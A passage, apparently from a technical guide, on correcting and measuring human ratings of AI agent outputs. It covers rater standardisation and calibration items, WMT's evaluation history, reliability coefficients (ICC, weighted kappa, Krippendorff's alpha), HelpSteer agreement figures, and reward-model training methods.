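| Either rater, standardised | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 | 0 | 1 |

If rater A is perfectly calibrated, rater B has an offset of 3 and a stretch of 0.5, so a behaviour that A scores −4 gets 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 from B. But if B is perfectly calibrated, A has an offset of −6 and a stretch of 2. Both descriptions fit the scores exactly, so we can't tell from the scores alone which rater is using the scale correctly.

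The raters rank the outputs identically, but in most projects only one person scores each output. If only A scores output 3 and only B scores output 1, output 3 gets 0 and output 1 gets +1. The developer would conclude that output 1 is better, although both raters think output 3 is.

The usual correction is to standardise each rater's scores:

z = (score − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

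This makes A's and B's scores identical, as the last row shows. Output 3 now gets 0 and output 1 gets −1.41, so they are in the right order again.

Standardising also removes the information that B rated every output as good. Suppose the five outputs are refundable tickets to Madrid at five different prices, and each leaves the user better off than having no ticket. B was right to give them all positive scores, but standardising makes the scores for outputs 1 and 2 negative. Because standardising puts zero at the rater's own average, even an agent that never does harm will get many scores below zero.

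Standardising does not change the shape of the distribution of a rater's scores. If a rater uses only the two ends of the scale, the standardised scores will still form two clumps.

Standardising also doesn't correct for raters who disagree on which outputs are better. The typical correlation between two of the English–Japanese annotators was only 0.27, and subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation leaves a correlation unchanged. After standardising, two such annotators would still differ by about √(2 × (1 − 0.27)) = 1.2 standard deviations on a typical sentence, compared with 1.4 for two people giving unrelated scores. Most of the disagreement between these annotators therefore didn't come from differences in generosity or range.

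### How WMT came to standardise scores

WMT has switched between scores and comparisons more than once. In the 1990s, evaluators for DARPA, the American defence research agency, scored translations from 1 to 5, using vague descriptions of the levels. For example, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), a 3 for preserving the meaning stood for "much meaning".

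WMT used the same kind of scale in 2006 and 2007. The organisers found that some annotators made up rules of thumb while others graded translations relative to each other. Annotators also agreed with each other more when they ranked translations, so WMT switched to ranking in 2008.

For many years, annotators ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time. The number of pairs to compare grew much faster than the number of systems, and a system could do well because annotators happened to compare it with poor ones. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that the rankings often contradicted each other. Like any comparisons, they also gave no absolute measure of quality.

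In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment, in which an annotator scores one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. The scores put the systems in much the same order as ranking had. In *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) estimated that each system would need about 2.5 hours of work instead of about 8, and conservatively described the saving as half. WMT made direct assessment its main method in 2017 and standardised each annotator's scores.

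At first, a WMT annotator scored a batch of about 100 separate sentences, and nearly every batch included all the systems, so generous and harsh annotators affected every system about equally. In 2019 WMT began presenting whole documents so that annotators could judge each sentence in context. A batch then had room for only a few documents, and often only some of the systems.

### Generous raters and easy goals

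That change exposed a weakness of standardising. Leaving out noise, a rater's mean is

mean = offset + stretch × average quality of the outputs they saw

A high mean can come from a generous rater or from good outputs, and standardising treats all of it as generosity.

Suppose raters C and D are equally strict. C scores hotel bookings, which the agent does well, and gives +3, +4 and +5. D scores flight bookings, which the agent does badly, and gives −1, 0 and +1. All six scores are accurate. But standardising each rater's scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the developer concludes that the agent is equally good at flights and hotels.

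When goals differ, it is more likely that differences in the agent's performance will be mistaken for differences in how raters use the scale. "Book any flight to Madrid" is easier than "book a refundable flight to Madrid for under $400", so a rater who mostly gets goals like the first will look generous. Developers may also assign goals by expertise, with travel agents rating bookings and accountants rating tax returns. Each group's average then depends on how well the agent does in that field.

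Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, tested whether standardising had been removing real differences between systems. If it removed only differences between annotators, deleting one system's scores and recalculating should leave the other systems in the same order. The table shows how many rankings changed. Each ranking covers one language pair in one year.

| What Knowles deleted | Order changed, separate sentences | Order changed, whole documents |
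|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of the changes were small, such as two similar systems swapping places. Deleting scores leaves less data, which could also make the order less stable. So Knowles repeated the test, lowering the human translations' scores instead of deleting them, and the document rankings were again the less stable ones. Some documents were also hard for almost every system, just as some goals are hard for every agent.

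The damage is worse in small batches. Knowles gives the example of a translation that scores 50 in a batch of four. If the batch's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, the translation's standardised score is 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, it is +0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it is −0.39. WMT sometimes standardised each batch separately, so two translations that one annotator scored the same could end up with different standardised scores.

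### Separating the rater from the goal

The simplest remedy is to assign outputs to raters at random, so that each rater's outputs have the same average quality, apart from chance. If true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average for 100 random outputs will typically be off by 3/√100 = 0.3 points, and the average for nine by 1 point. Subtracting a rater's mean when it is based on so few scores can add more error than it removes, unless the raters differ a lot in generosity.

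John Langford, programme chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), who quote him in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, say that small samples are a common problem with such corrections. That may be what went wrong at the conference.

Another remedy is to have every rater score some outputs for every kind of goal. If D also rates the hotel outputs and gives them an average of +4, C and D are equally strict and the agent really is worse at flights. If D gives them an average of 0, D is harsher than C.

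Calibration items, which every rater scores, make this comparison more precise. Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from a shared set, so that any difference between annotators comes from the annotators themselves. For goal-relative ratings, a developer can go further and have experienced raters agree on the right scores beforehand. A new rater scores the same items without seeing the agreed scores, and the developer fits an offset and a stretch. If rater B's are 3 and 0.5, the correction is

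corrected score = (score − 3) / 0.5

B's +1 becomes −4, and B's +3 becomes 0. Unlike standardising, this correction keeps the meaning of zero, because the agreed scores fix it. But dividing by 0.5 also doubles the noise in B's ratings, so an error of one point becomes an error of two.

The correction also depends on having enough items. If a rater's noise is 1.5 points, 20 items are enough to estimate the offset to within about 1.5/√20 = 0.3 points, while five items give an estimate to within about 0.7. Estimating the stretch also requires items that differ widely in quality. With 20 items whose agreed scores have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error in the stretch is about 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the error is about 0.3, and the developer can barely tell a stretch of 1 from one of 0.7. Knowles and Lo also suggest choosing the items by hand so that the set includes both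 good and bad work.

The more sentences each person rates, the smaller the share of their work a shared set takes up. The typical English–Chinese annotator in 2022 scored another 3,600 sentences, so a shared set of 100 was about 3% of the work. The typical English–Japanese annotator scored only 800 more, so it was 11%.

Repeating a few items at the start and end of a session will show whether a rater's scoring is drifting. Putting the remaining outputs in a different random order for each rater keeps the influence of the previous item from always helping or hurting the same output, though it doesn't remove that influence.

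Survey researchers use a related method called anchoring vignettes, in which people rate themselves and a few short descriptions of imaginary people. In a 2004 study, Gary King and his colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the imaginary people.

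A rater could score two invented cases, one in which the agent books a refundable ticket to the wrong city and one in which it does nothing. If the rater gives them +1 and +3, a real booking that gets +2 falls between the two, so it counts as mildly harmful. This works even when a rater's habits are too irregular to correct with an offset and a stretch, provided that all raters understand the cases in the same way and each scores real outputs the same way they score the cases. The cases shouldn't repeat the printed anchors, because raters would copy the printed scores. A rater who gives +3 to an agent that did nothing has probably misunderstood the scale, and explaining it again is better than correcting their scores.

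When raters score different numbers of outputs for different goals, a mixed model can estimate everything together:

score = overall average + rater + goal + output + noise

The rater term is how generous a person is compared with the average rater, and the goal term is how well the agent does on that goal. The developer subtracts the rater term from each score. If a person has given few scores, the model moves the estimate of their generosity towards zero. Suppose raters' generosity typically varies by 1 point, and whatever the rater and goal terms don't explain typically varies by 3. Someone whose scores are 2 points higher than expected gets a correction of 1 point after nine scores, and 1.8 points after 90.

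The mixed model still needs some goals that several people have rated. If C rates only hotels, D rates only flights and nobody else rates either, the model can't separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the goal. It also can't detect generosity that all raters share, because it compares raters only with each other. Shared generosity is likely, since people who train agents tend to praise more than they scold. Detecting it requires items with agreed scores.

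Some apparent harshness comes from how a rater reads the goal. A rater who treats a goal's $400 price as a hard limit will look harsh, but only on goals that mention a price. If a rater's scores are low for one kind of goal and normal elsewhere, the developer should clarify the goal before correcting the scores.

### What replaced standardised scores

WMT has since put more effort into helping annotators give good scores in the first place. In 2022 it added written descriptions to the slider. It later adopted error span annotation, in which annotators mark the mistakes in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that annotators agreed more and worked 32% faster with this method than with an older one in which experts also classify each mistake.

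For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) chose Zouhar and colleagues' larger version of the side-by-side scoring that Song and colleagues tested. Annotators see several translations of the same document together, mark the mistakes in each, and score each in steps of 5, with written anchors. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a human, showing them one to four translations at a time.

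| Translations shown together | Time per passage | Average gap between two annotators | Average gap when one annotator scored twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 8.4 points |

Showing annotators three items at a time was fastest and produced the closest agreement between them, but individual annotators were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one item at a time.

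Zouhar and colleagues rank the systems by plain averages, without standardising, because each annotator scored every system's translation of a document, over several screens if necessary. A generous annotator or an easy document therefore raised the scores of all ten systems. A developer could also use plain averages by having the same person score every version of a booking agent on a given request.

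Showing annotators two translations at a time instead of one also raised the scores of all ten sources, by 5 to 11 points out of 100, and the weakest system gained most. On a scale from −5 to +5, that would be a shift of 0.5 to 1.1 points. Developers therefore shouldn't pool scores collected singly with scores collected side by side unless they have measured the difference.

### When nobody knows the raters' habits

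When developers have no calibration items and no reason to assume that raters' scores differ only by an offset and a stretch, they often keep only each rater's ranking of the outputs. Wang and Shah prove that this can discard useful information.

The simplest case has two outputs and two raters, and a coin toss decides who scores which. Each rater gives higher scores to better outputs but can otherwise use the numbers in any way, even one chosen by an adversary to defeat the method. Since each rater sees only one output, there are no rankings to use, so a method that relies on rankings can only guess and picks the better output half the time.

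Picking the output with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. In the table of raters A and B, output 1 is better than output 3. If A scores output 3 and B scores output 1, output 3 wins by +1 to 0. If they swap, output 1 wins by +3 to −4. The method is therefore right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of raters.

Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring output only with a certain probability, which grows with the gap between the scores:

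probability = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

| Who scored what | Score for output 1 | Score for output 3 | Gap | Chance of correctly picking output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scored output 3, B scored output 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| A scored output 1, B scored output 3 | −4 | +3 | 7 | 94% |

The average chance of being right is 59%. The rule works because the gap between the scores is larger when the generous rater has the better output. Generosity and quality then both push the scores apart, whereas they partly cancel out when the generous rater has the worse output. A wide gap is therefore a sign that the higher-scored output is better, whatever the raters' habits.

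When many raters each score one of the two outputs, comparing the mean or median scores can fail to beat guessing, however many raters there are, because each new rater brings their own scoring habits. Pairing the raters, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always beats guessing. Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each rater scores two outputs. They show that if all true orders are equally likely to begin with, a method using scores beats every method that uses only rankings.

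The proof assumes that raters agree about which outputs are better, so it doesn't cover raters who read the goal differently. It also assumes that a better output always gets a strictly higher score. On an eleven-point scale, people will often give two outputs the same score, and if both raters do this, the rule is no better than guessing. The two-output result still holds when the scores contain random noise, but Wang and Shah were considering careful work such as peer review. They exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

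The result is also little help in deciding whether to collect ratings or comparisons. Under the same assumptions, a single rater who saw both outputs would have compared them correctly every time.

The rule is also less accurate than picking the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In Wang and Shah's simulation, true quality ranged from 0 to 1. With two perfectly calibrated raters, picking the higher score was always right, while the randomised rule was right about 62% of the time. When one rater added a full point to every score, picking the higher score was right half the time and the randomised rule about 55%. If a developer can get even a few calibration items, estimating the raters' offsets is likely to work better.

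## Measuring whether raters are consistent

Even after correcting for generosity and range, a developer needs to know how far to trust the scores. A rater may score the same booking differently a month later. Two raters may put the same bookings in different orders, or in the same order with different numbers. Each problem needs its own measurement, because raters can pass one test and fail another. Someone who gives every output +3 repeats their own scores perfectly but doesn't distinguish good bookings from bad ones. Raters A and B, who differ in offset and stretch, rank their five outputs in the same order but never give the same output the same score.

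### Splitting up the variation

Rater A gave the five outputs −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4, and rater B gave them +1, +2, +3, +4 and +5. The correlation between their scores is 1.00, because B's score is always half of A's plus 3. This is enough for a developer who only needs the order of the outputs, but it doesn't show that A thinks two of them did harm and B thinks none did.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. The ten scores average 1.5. Output 1 averages −1.5, which is 3 lower, and rater A averages 0, which is 1.5 lower. If only these two effects mattered, A would have given output 1 a score of 1.5 − 3 − 1.5 = −3. A gave it −4, which leaves a residual of −1. Squaring the output effect, rater effect and residual for each of the ten scores, then adding up each kind separately, gives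 these totals.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 45 | 4 | 11.25 |
| Raters | 22.5 | 1 | 22.5 |
| Residual | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

The mean square is the sum of squares divided by the degrees of freedom. Noise inflates the mean squares for outputs and raters, so we subtract the residual from each. We then divide by the number of scores behind each average, which is two for an output and five for a rater:

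variance between outputs = (11.25 − 1.25) / 2 = 5

variance between raters = (22.5 − 1.25) / 5 = 4.25

residual variance = 1.25

The ICC has a consistency form, which leaves out differences in generosity, and an absolute-agreement form, which counts them as error:

ICC(C,1) = outputs / (outputs + residual) = 5 / 6.25 = 0.80

ICC(A,1) = outputs / (outputs + raters + residual) = 5 / 10.5 = 0.48

The 1 means the figure applies to a single rater's score. Consistency is below 1, even though A and B rank the outputs in the same order, because B's scores are spread half as far apart as A's and that difference is counted in the residual. Many papers use the older names ICC(3,1) for the consistency formula and ICC(2,1) for the agreement formula.

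### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement we would expect by chance. The usual version for rating scales squares the differences, so a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. A and B differ by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the average of the squares is 11. If we instead pair every score of A's with every score of B's, the average is 19. Kappa is therefore

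1 − 11 / 19 = 0.42

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but a different idea of chance. It mixes all ten scores together and takes the average squared difference between any two of them, which is 16.1. Alpha is

1 − 11 / 16.1 = 0.32

This version of alpha is for evenly spaced numbers, and others are for ranks and categories. Alpha's main practical advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing scores, while kappa works on two raters at a time.

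The scores from raters A and B give 1.00, 0.80, 0.48, 0.42 or 0.32, depending on the coefficient, so "our raters reached 0.80" is meaningless without the coefficient's name. A and B also give the same sign to only two of the five outputs. Which figure matters depends on how the developer will use the scores.

| Use of the scores | What to report |
|---|---|
| One rater scores every output, and the developer needs only the order | Rank correlation or ICC(C,1) |
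| Different raters score different outputs, and the developer pools the scores | ICC(A,1) |
| Many raters each score a few of the outputs | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A negative score blocks an action or triggers a review | How often raters give the same sign |

Goal-relative ratings usually need the agreement form of the ICC, because −4 and +1 mean different things on the scale. If the developer corrects the scores first, it makes sense to report ICC(A,1) before and after.

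When most outputs are good, raters can often agree on sign by chance. If two raters each give a positive score 90% of the time and choose at random, they will match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of outputs. A more informative measure is the share of outputs scored below zero by at least one rater that were scored below zero by both. A and B had two such outputs, and only one of them scored each output below zero.

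### Easy goals and hard goals

Pooling scores from different goals can make raters look far more reliable than they are. Suppose raters E and F both score four hotel bookings, which the agent does well, and four flight bookings, which it does badly.

| | Hotel 1 | Hotel 2 | Hotel 3 | Hotel 4 | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Flight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater E | +3 | +3 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
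| Rater F | +3 | +5 | +3 | +5 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

E's scores don't help predict F's within either task, and ICC(C,1) is 0 for both hotels and flights. When calculated from all eight outputs together, it is 0.90, but only because E and F agree that the agent is better at hotels than at flights.

The 0.90 is a fair figure if the developer only wants to compare tasks. But an agent learning to book flights needs to know which flight booking was better, and it can't learn that from these scores. Developers should therefore calculate the coefficients within each goal. If there are only a few outputs per goal, each separate coefficient will be very unstable, so developers should instead average the mean squares across goals and calculate one ICC from the averages.

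*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) may show the same effect in real ratings. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages, using five-point scales for eight qualities such as empathy and relevance. The agreement ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities. Pooling the qualities gave 0.269, higher than six of the eight separate figures. Even with 360 responses, the 95% interval for relevance ran from 0.18 to 0.33, so a coefficient from a few dozen outputs is only a rough guide.

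Reliability can also be low because the outputs hardly differ. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated AI counsellors talking to simulated clients. The ICC for one skill was 0.03, and the clients' lack of resistance had left few chances to observe that skill. To distinguish such cases from careless rating, a developer should report the typical gap between two raters in points as well as the ICC. For A and B the gap is √11 = 3.3 points, which is large no matter how much the outputs differ.

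### Averaging several raters

When several people score the same output, their average is more reliable than any one score, because independent errors partly cancel. If r is the reliability of one rater, the noise makes up 1 − r of the variation, and averaging m raters divides it by m. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

| One rater | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.80 |
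|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2 |

The formula turns Jafari and colleagues' pooled single-rater figure of 0.269 into 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists, which matches the figure they report. Developers can also use this kind of calculation to plan how many raters they need. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), ten linguists rated 400 generated sentences in Kanuri so that the researchers could work out how few of these scarce raters would be enough.

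Papers that report only the reliability of an average can make individual scores look more reliable than they are. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), experienced tutors rated responses to a student's mistake in mathematics. For overall quality, the ICC for the average of six tutors was 0.81 on one set of conversations and 0.77 on another. Running the formula backwards gives about 0.42 and 0.36 for one tutor. A developer who used the same rating guide but hired only one tutor per response should expect the lower figures.

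Other recent studies directly report the reliability of a single rating. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses* (2026) gives 0.49 to 0.55 for people judging how well language models had interpreted someone's words. These figures use the consistency form, which ignores differences in how generous raters are. In the counselling study, the agreement form was 0.03 on one criterion and 0.20 to 0.26 on the other four.

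The counselling study also reports 0.79 to 0.84 for averages on those four criteria. But only 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript, and for panels of that size the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.67 to 0.78. According to the paper, its higher figures don't estimate the reliability of the actual transcript averages, because different experts rated different transcripts.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, such as forgetting to open the fare conditions.

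### Agreement before and after filtering

The best-known agreement figures for ratings of language models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated one response at a time from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Only one person rated each response, so agreement can't be calculated.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) drew at least three annotators per response from a pool of about 1,000, and each annotator rated two responses to the same request in turn. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) later released comparisons of the same kind of response pairs, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no 0. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa at each stage.

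| Stage | Helpfulness ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial or raw answers | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the three closest answers | 0.706 | Not reported |
| After also dropping items on which those three answers still differed by more than 2 | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounded to 0 | Does not apply | 0.878 |

(The comparisons went through the filtering steps in the table, but the clearer guidelines and annotator checks in the second row describe the ratings.)

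Some of the improvement in the ratings is real, because Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. But keeping only the three closest scores out of five raises agreement automatically. Suppose five people score an agent's purchase −5, −4, +3, +4 and +4. Only +3, +4 and +4 are kept, so the purchase enters the dataset as an uncontroversial success, although two raters thought it did serious damage.

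The final HelpSteer2 dataset excludes about half of the annotations collected. Filtering may well produce better training data, and reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did very well on benchmarks at the time. But 0.791 describes only the ratings that were kept. For a developer who wants to know how well two new raters will agree, a better guide is 0.465, or a fresh sample rated under the improved guidelines.

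Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators, including software engineers and people with science degrees, for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, ranging by subject from 0.857 for multilingual requests to 0.897 for code. These figures also come from filtered data, so they can't show how much the specialists themselves improved agreement.

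HelpSteer2 also shows that kappa can be low when outputs hardly differ. Kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after filtering, but the average response scored 3.64 out of 4, so there was little variation for raters to agree about.

### Agreeing with oneself

Two raters can't be expected to agree with each other more than each agrees with themselves, so a developer needs the same person to score some items more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such repeated scores.

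They then ran their own small test, in which sixteen people labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and again two weeks later. Participants gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, while two different people agreed in 66.7%. Self-agreement ranged from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for a grammatical task. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech, had found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

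These are raw percentages for tasks with two or three possible labels, so some of the matches are due to chance. But Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones. The result suggests that a person could easily label a difficult case differently if asked again.

The standard evidence on numerical ratings comes from films. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) asked people to rate the same films more than once on a five-star scale. The typical difference between a person's ratings of one film was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings were compared. If we stretch the five stars to cover −5 to +5, that is roughly 1.4 to 2.0 points. Film ratings measure taste, and a stated goal may make people more consistent, but a change from +3 to +1 on a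 second rating would still be unsurprising.

Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed studies in which people became less consistent as the interval between the two scorings grew, from minutes to days in one case and from a week to a month in another. A rater who sees a booking twice in one afternoon may remember the first score.

Repeated scores also show how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. Suppose one person's scores for the same outputs, given two weeks apart, correlate at 0.85, while scores from two different people correlate at 0.40. About 15% of the variation is then noise, since it changes when the same person rates again. Another 40% is shared between raters, and the remaining 45% comes from judgements that each rater repeats but others don't share. More careful rating would reduce only the noise.

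### Error or real disagreement

A rater who repeats a rating can still be wrong. But when raters disagree and each repeats their own rating, the developer has to consider that each may have a good reason.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at the disagreements that most datasets throw away. They obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings from before the filtering, along with MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. In HelpSteer2 they counted the response with the higher rating as the preferred one. Leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.389 and 0.268. (The HelpSteer2 figure is lower than the 0.465 for single ratings partly because it concerns the gap between two ratings,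 which contains the noise of both.)

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response was | 38% | 44% |
| How it was laid out | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear request, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response was an in-character introduction and the other showed a command prompt, and both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

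Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake. The table broadly supports this, although errors played a part in about a quarter of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. Assigning disagreements to their categories also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently, kappa was just under 0.6. For goal-relative ratings, a well-written goal could settle some of these disputes in advance, such as what an unclear request meant or whether the user wanted a short answer.

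The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had the advantages that usually improve agreement: professional training, a written description of every score, and 90 minutes of practice together beforehand. They agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of what an AI can do (ICC = 0.087). One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

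Interviews showed that this was because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more generous one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeking professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. That seems wrong, because the ICC was slightly positive, so the raters' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together. A large gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative.

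Jafari and colleagues argue that disagreements like this come from incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them. Their account of what the psychiatrists believe is convincing, but a developer can still decide whether the AI must give an explicit reminder and write that decision into the goal. The psychiatrists would then probably agree on whether a response met the goal, even if one of them thought the requirement was unnecessary.

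According to the Spearman-Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.087 to 0.80 would require averaging the ratings of 42 psychiatrists. That average would be very stable, but it might reflect a standard that none of them would use.

### When −4 and +4 average to 0

Suppose a user asks an agent to "get me to Madrid for the wedding on Saturday" and the agent buys the last seat for $900. One rater gives +4 because the user will be at the wedding. Another gives −4 because nobody approved spending $900. The average is 0, the same score as booking nothing, even though both raters think the purchase mattered a great deal.

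Random noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points between two raters. If each rater's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points. Noise would then produce a gap of 3 or more on about one output in six, and averaging the scores is a sensible response. It would produce a gap of 8 or more on only about one output in 6,000. When raters are that far apart, one of them has usually made a slip, missed a fact or read the goal differently.

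The 0 would be correct in one case, where half of users would be delighted with the $900 ticket, half would be furious, and the raters represent them fairly. Buying the ticket would then do no good on average. But the average still doesn't show that the best course is to ask before paying, which could help the first group and spare the second.

Dropping such cases keeps the false zero out of the training data, but it also removes the purchases on which the agent most needs guidance. Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of comparisons whose average rounded to 0.

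It is better to store every score separately, with the rater's identity and a short reason, than to store only an average. The developer can still calculate the average later without losing the individual scores. Scores of −4 and +4, −1 and +1, and 0 and 0 all average 0, but only the last pair means that both raters saw no effect.

The reasons are needed because the cause of an inconsistency is hard to work out afterwards. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify it from the agreement figures. They expected a text to be a matter of opinion if people disagreed with each other but repeated their own labels, and ambiguous if people also contradicted themselves. But when two researchers sorted the texts by hand, their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending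 on the task.

Some disagreements will remain after the developer has checked the facts and clarified the goal. The developer can handle these as Zhang and colleagues did, by keeping the whole distribution of scores and training a model to predict it. Their model estimated how likely annotators were to give each score from 1 to 5, and flagged a response as divisive when both 1 and 5 were likely. On HelpSteer2, it ranked a seriously disputed pair of responses as more divisive than an undisputed pair 65% of the time, compared with 48% to 49% for models that predicted a single score and 50% for guessing. That is a modest success, but storing only the average would give the $900 ticket the same score as booking nothing.

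## Training a reward model on the ratings

After correcting the scores, the developer fits a reward model r(x, y, g) to them. The model can predict the score itself, which of the eleven steps a rater would choose, or which of two scored outputs got the higher score.

| Method | What it assumes | Effect of a generous rater | Keeps the zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Every step on the scale is the same size | Raises the predictions, unless the developer corrects the scores first | Yes |
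| Ordinal classification | The steps have an order but can differ in size | Shifts the boundaries between scores, which the model can learn for each rater | Yes, through the boundaries on either side of 0 |
| Pairs within one rater and goal | Only the order of the two scores matters | None | No |

### Predicting the score

Regression looks for predictions that make

(r(x, y, g) − s)²

as small as possible on average, where s is the score a rater gave. If the model predicts +3 for a booking that got +5, the loss is 2² = 4. Predicting −1 for a booking that got +1 also costs 4, although this mistake turns a slightly useful action into a slightly harmful one. Squared error treats a two-point miss the same way everywhere on the scale.

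A reward model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average score. If half the raters give the $900 wedding ticket −4 and half give it +4, the model learns to predict 0. The model's inputs also don't include who gave each score, so if a generous rater scored most of the hotel bookings, its predictions for hotel bookings will be too high.

A reward model trained by regression predicts scores on the raters' own scale. The regression models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* learned from ratings between 0 and 4 and typically predict scores in that range, where a 4 still means "perfectly helpful". A developer could therefore discard every output with a predicted score below some threshold.

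### Learning the boundaries between scores

An ordinal model gives each output a hidden strength q and learns ten boundaries that divide the possible strengths into eleven scores. In a common version, the chance that a rater's score lies above a boundary b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(q − b)))

Suppose the boundary between −1 and 0 is at −0.5 and the one between 0 and +1 is at 0.5. A booking with a strength of 1.5 then has an 88% chance of scoring at least 0 and a 73% chance of scoring above 0. That leaves a 15% chance of exactly 0 and a 12% chance of a negative score. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the score the rater chose.

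The steps don't have to be equally wide. If raters save −5 for disasters, the model can put the boundary between −5 and −4 far below the others. It can also learn separate boundaries for each rater, lower for a generous one, but the developer still needs calibration items to find out which raters place zero correctly.

A simpler classifier treats the eleven scores as unrelated categories. It can represent a ticket that gets −4 from half the raters and +4 from the other half. But it has to learn from the data that +4 is closer to +5 than to −5, so it will probably need more ratings.

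White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different formula to train simulated robots. Their model predicts a reward for each moment of a short clip and adds the rewards up. They rescale these totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. If R is a clip's rescaled total, the probability of a rating whose range runs from L to U is proportional to

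exp(−k × (R − L) × (R − U))

where a larger k means that the rater is more consistent. With five equally wide ratings, k = 30 and R = 0.5, the middle rating gets a probability of 62% and its two neighbours get 19% each.

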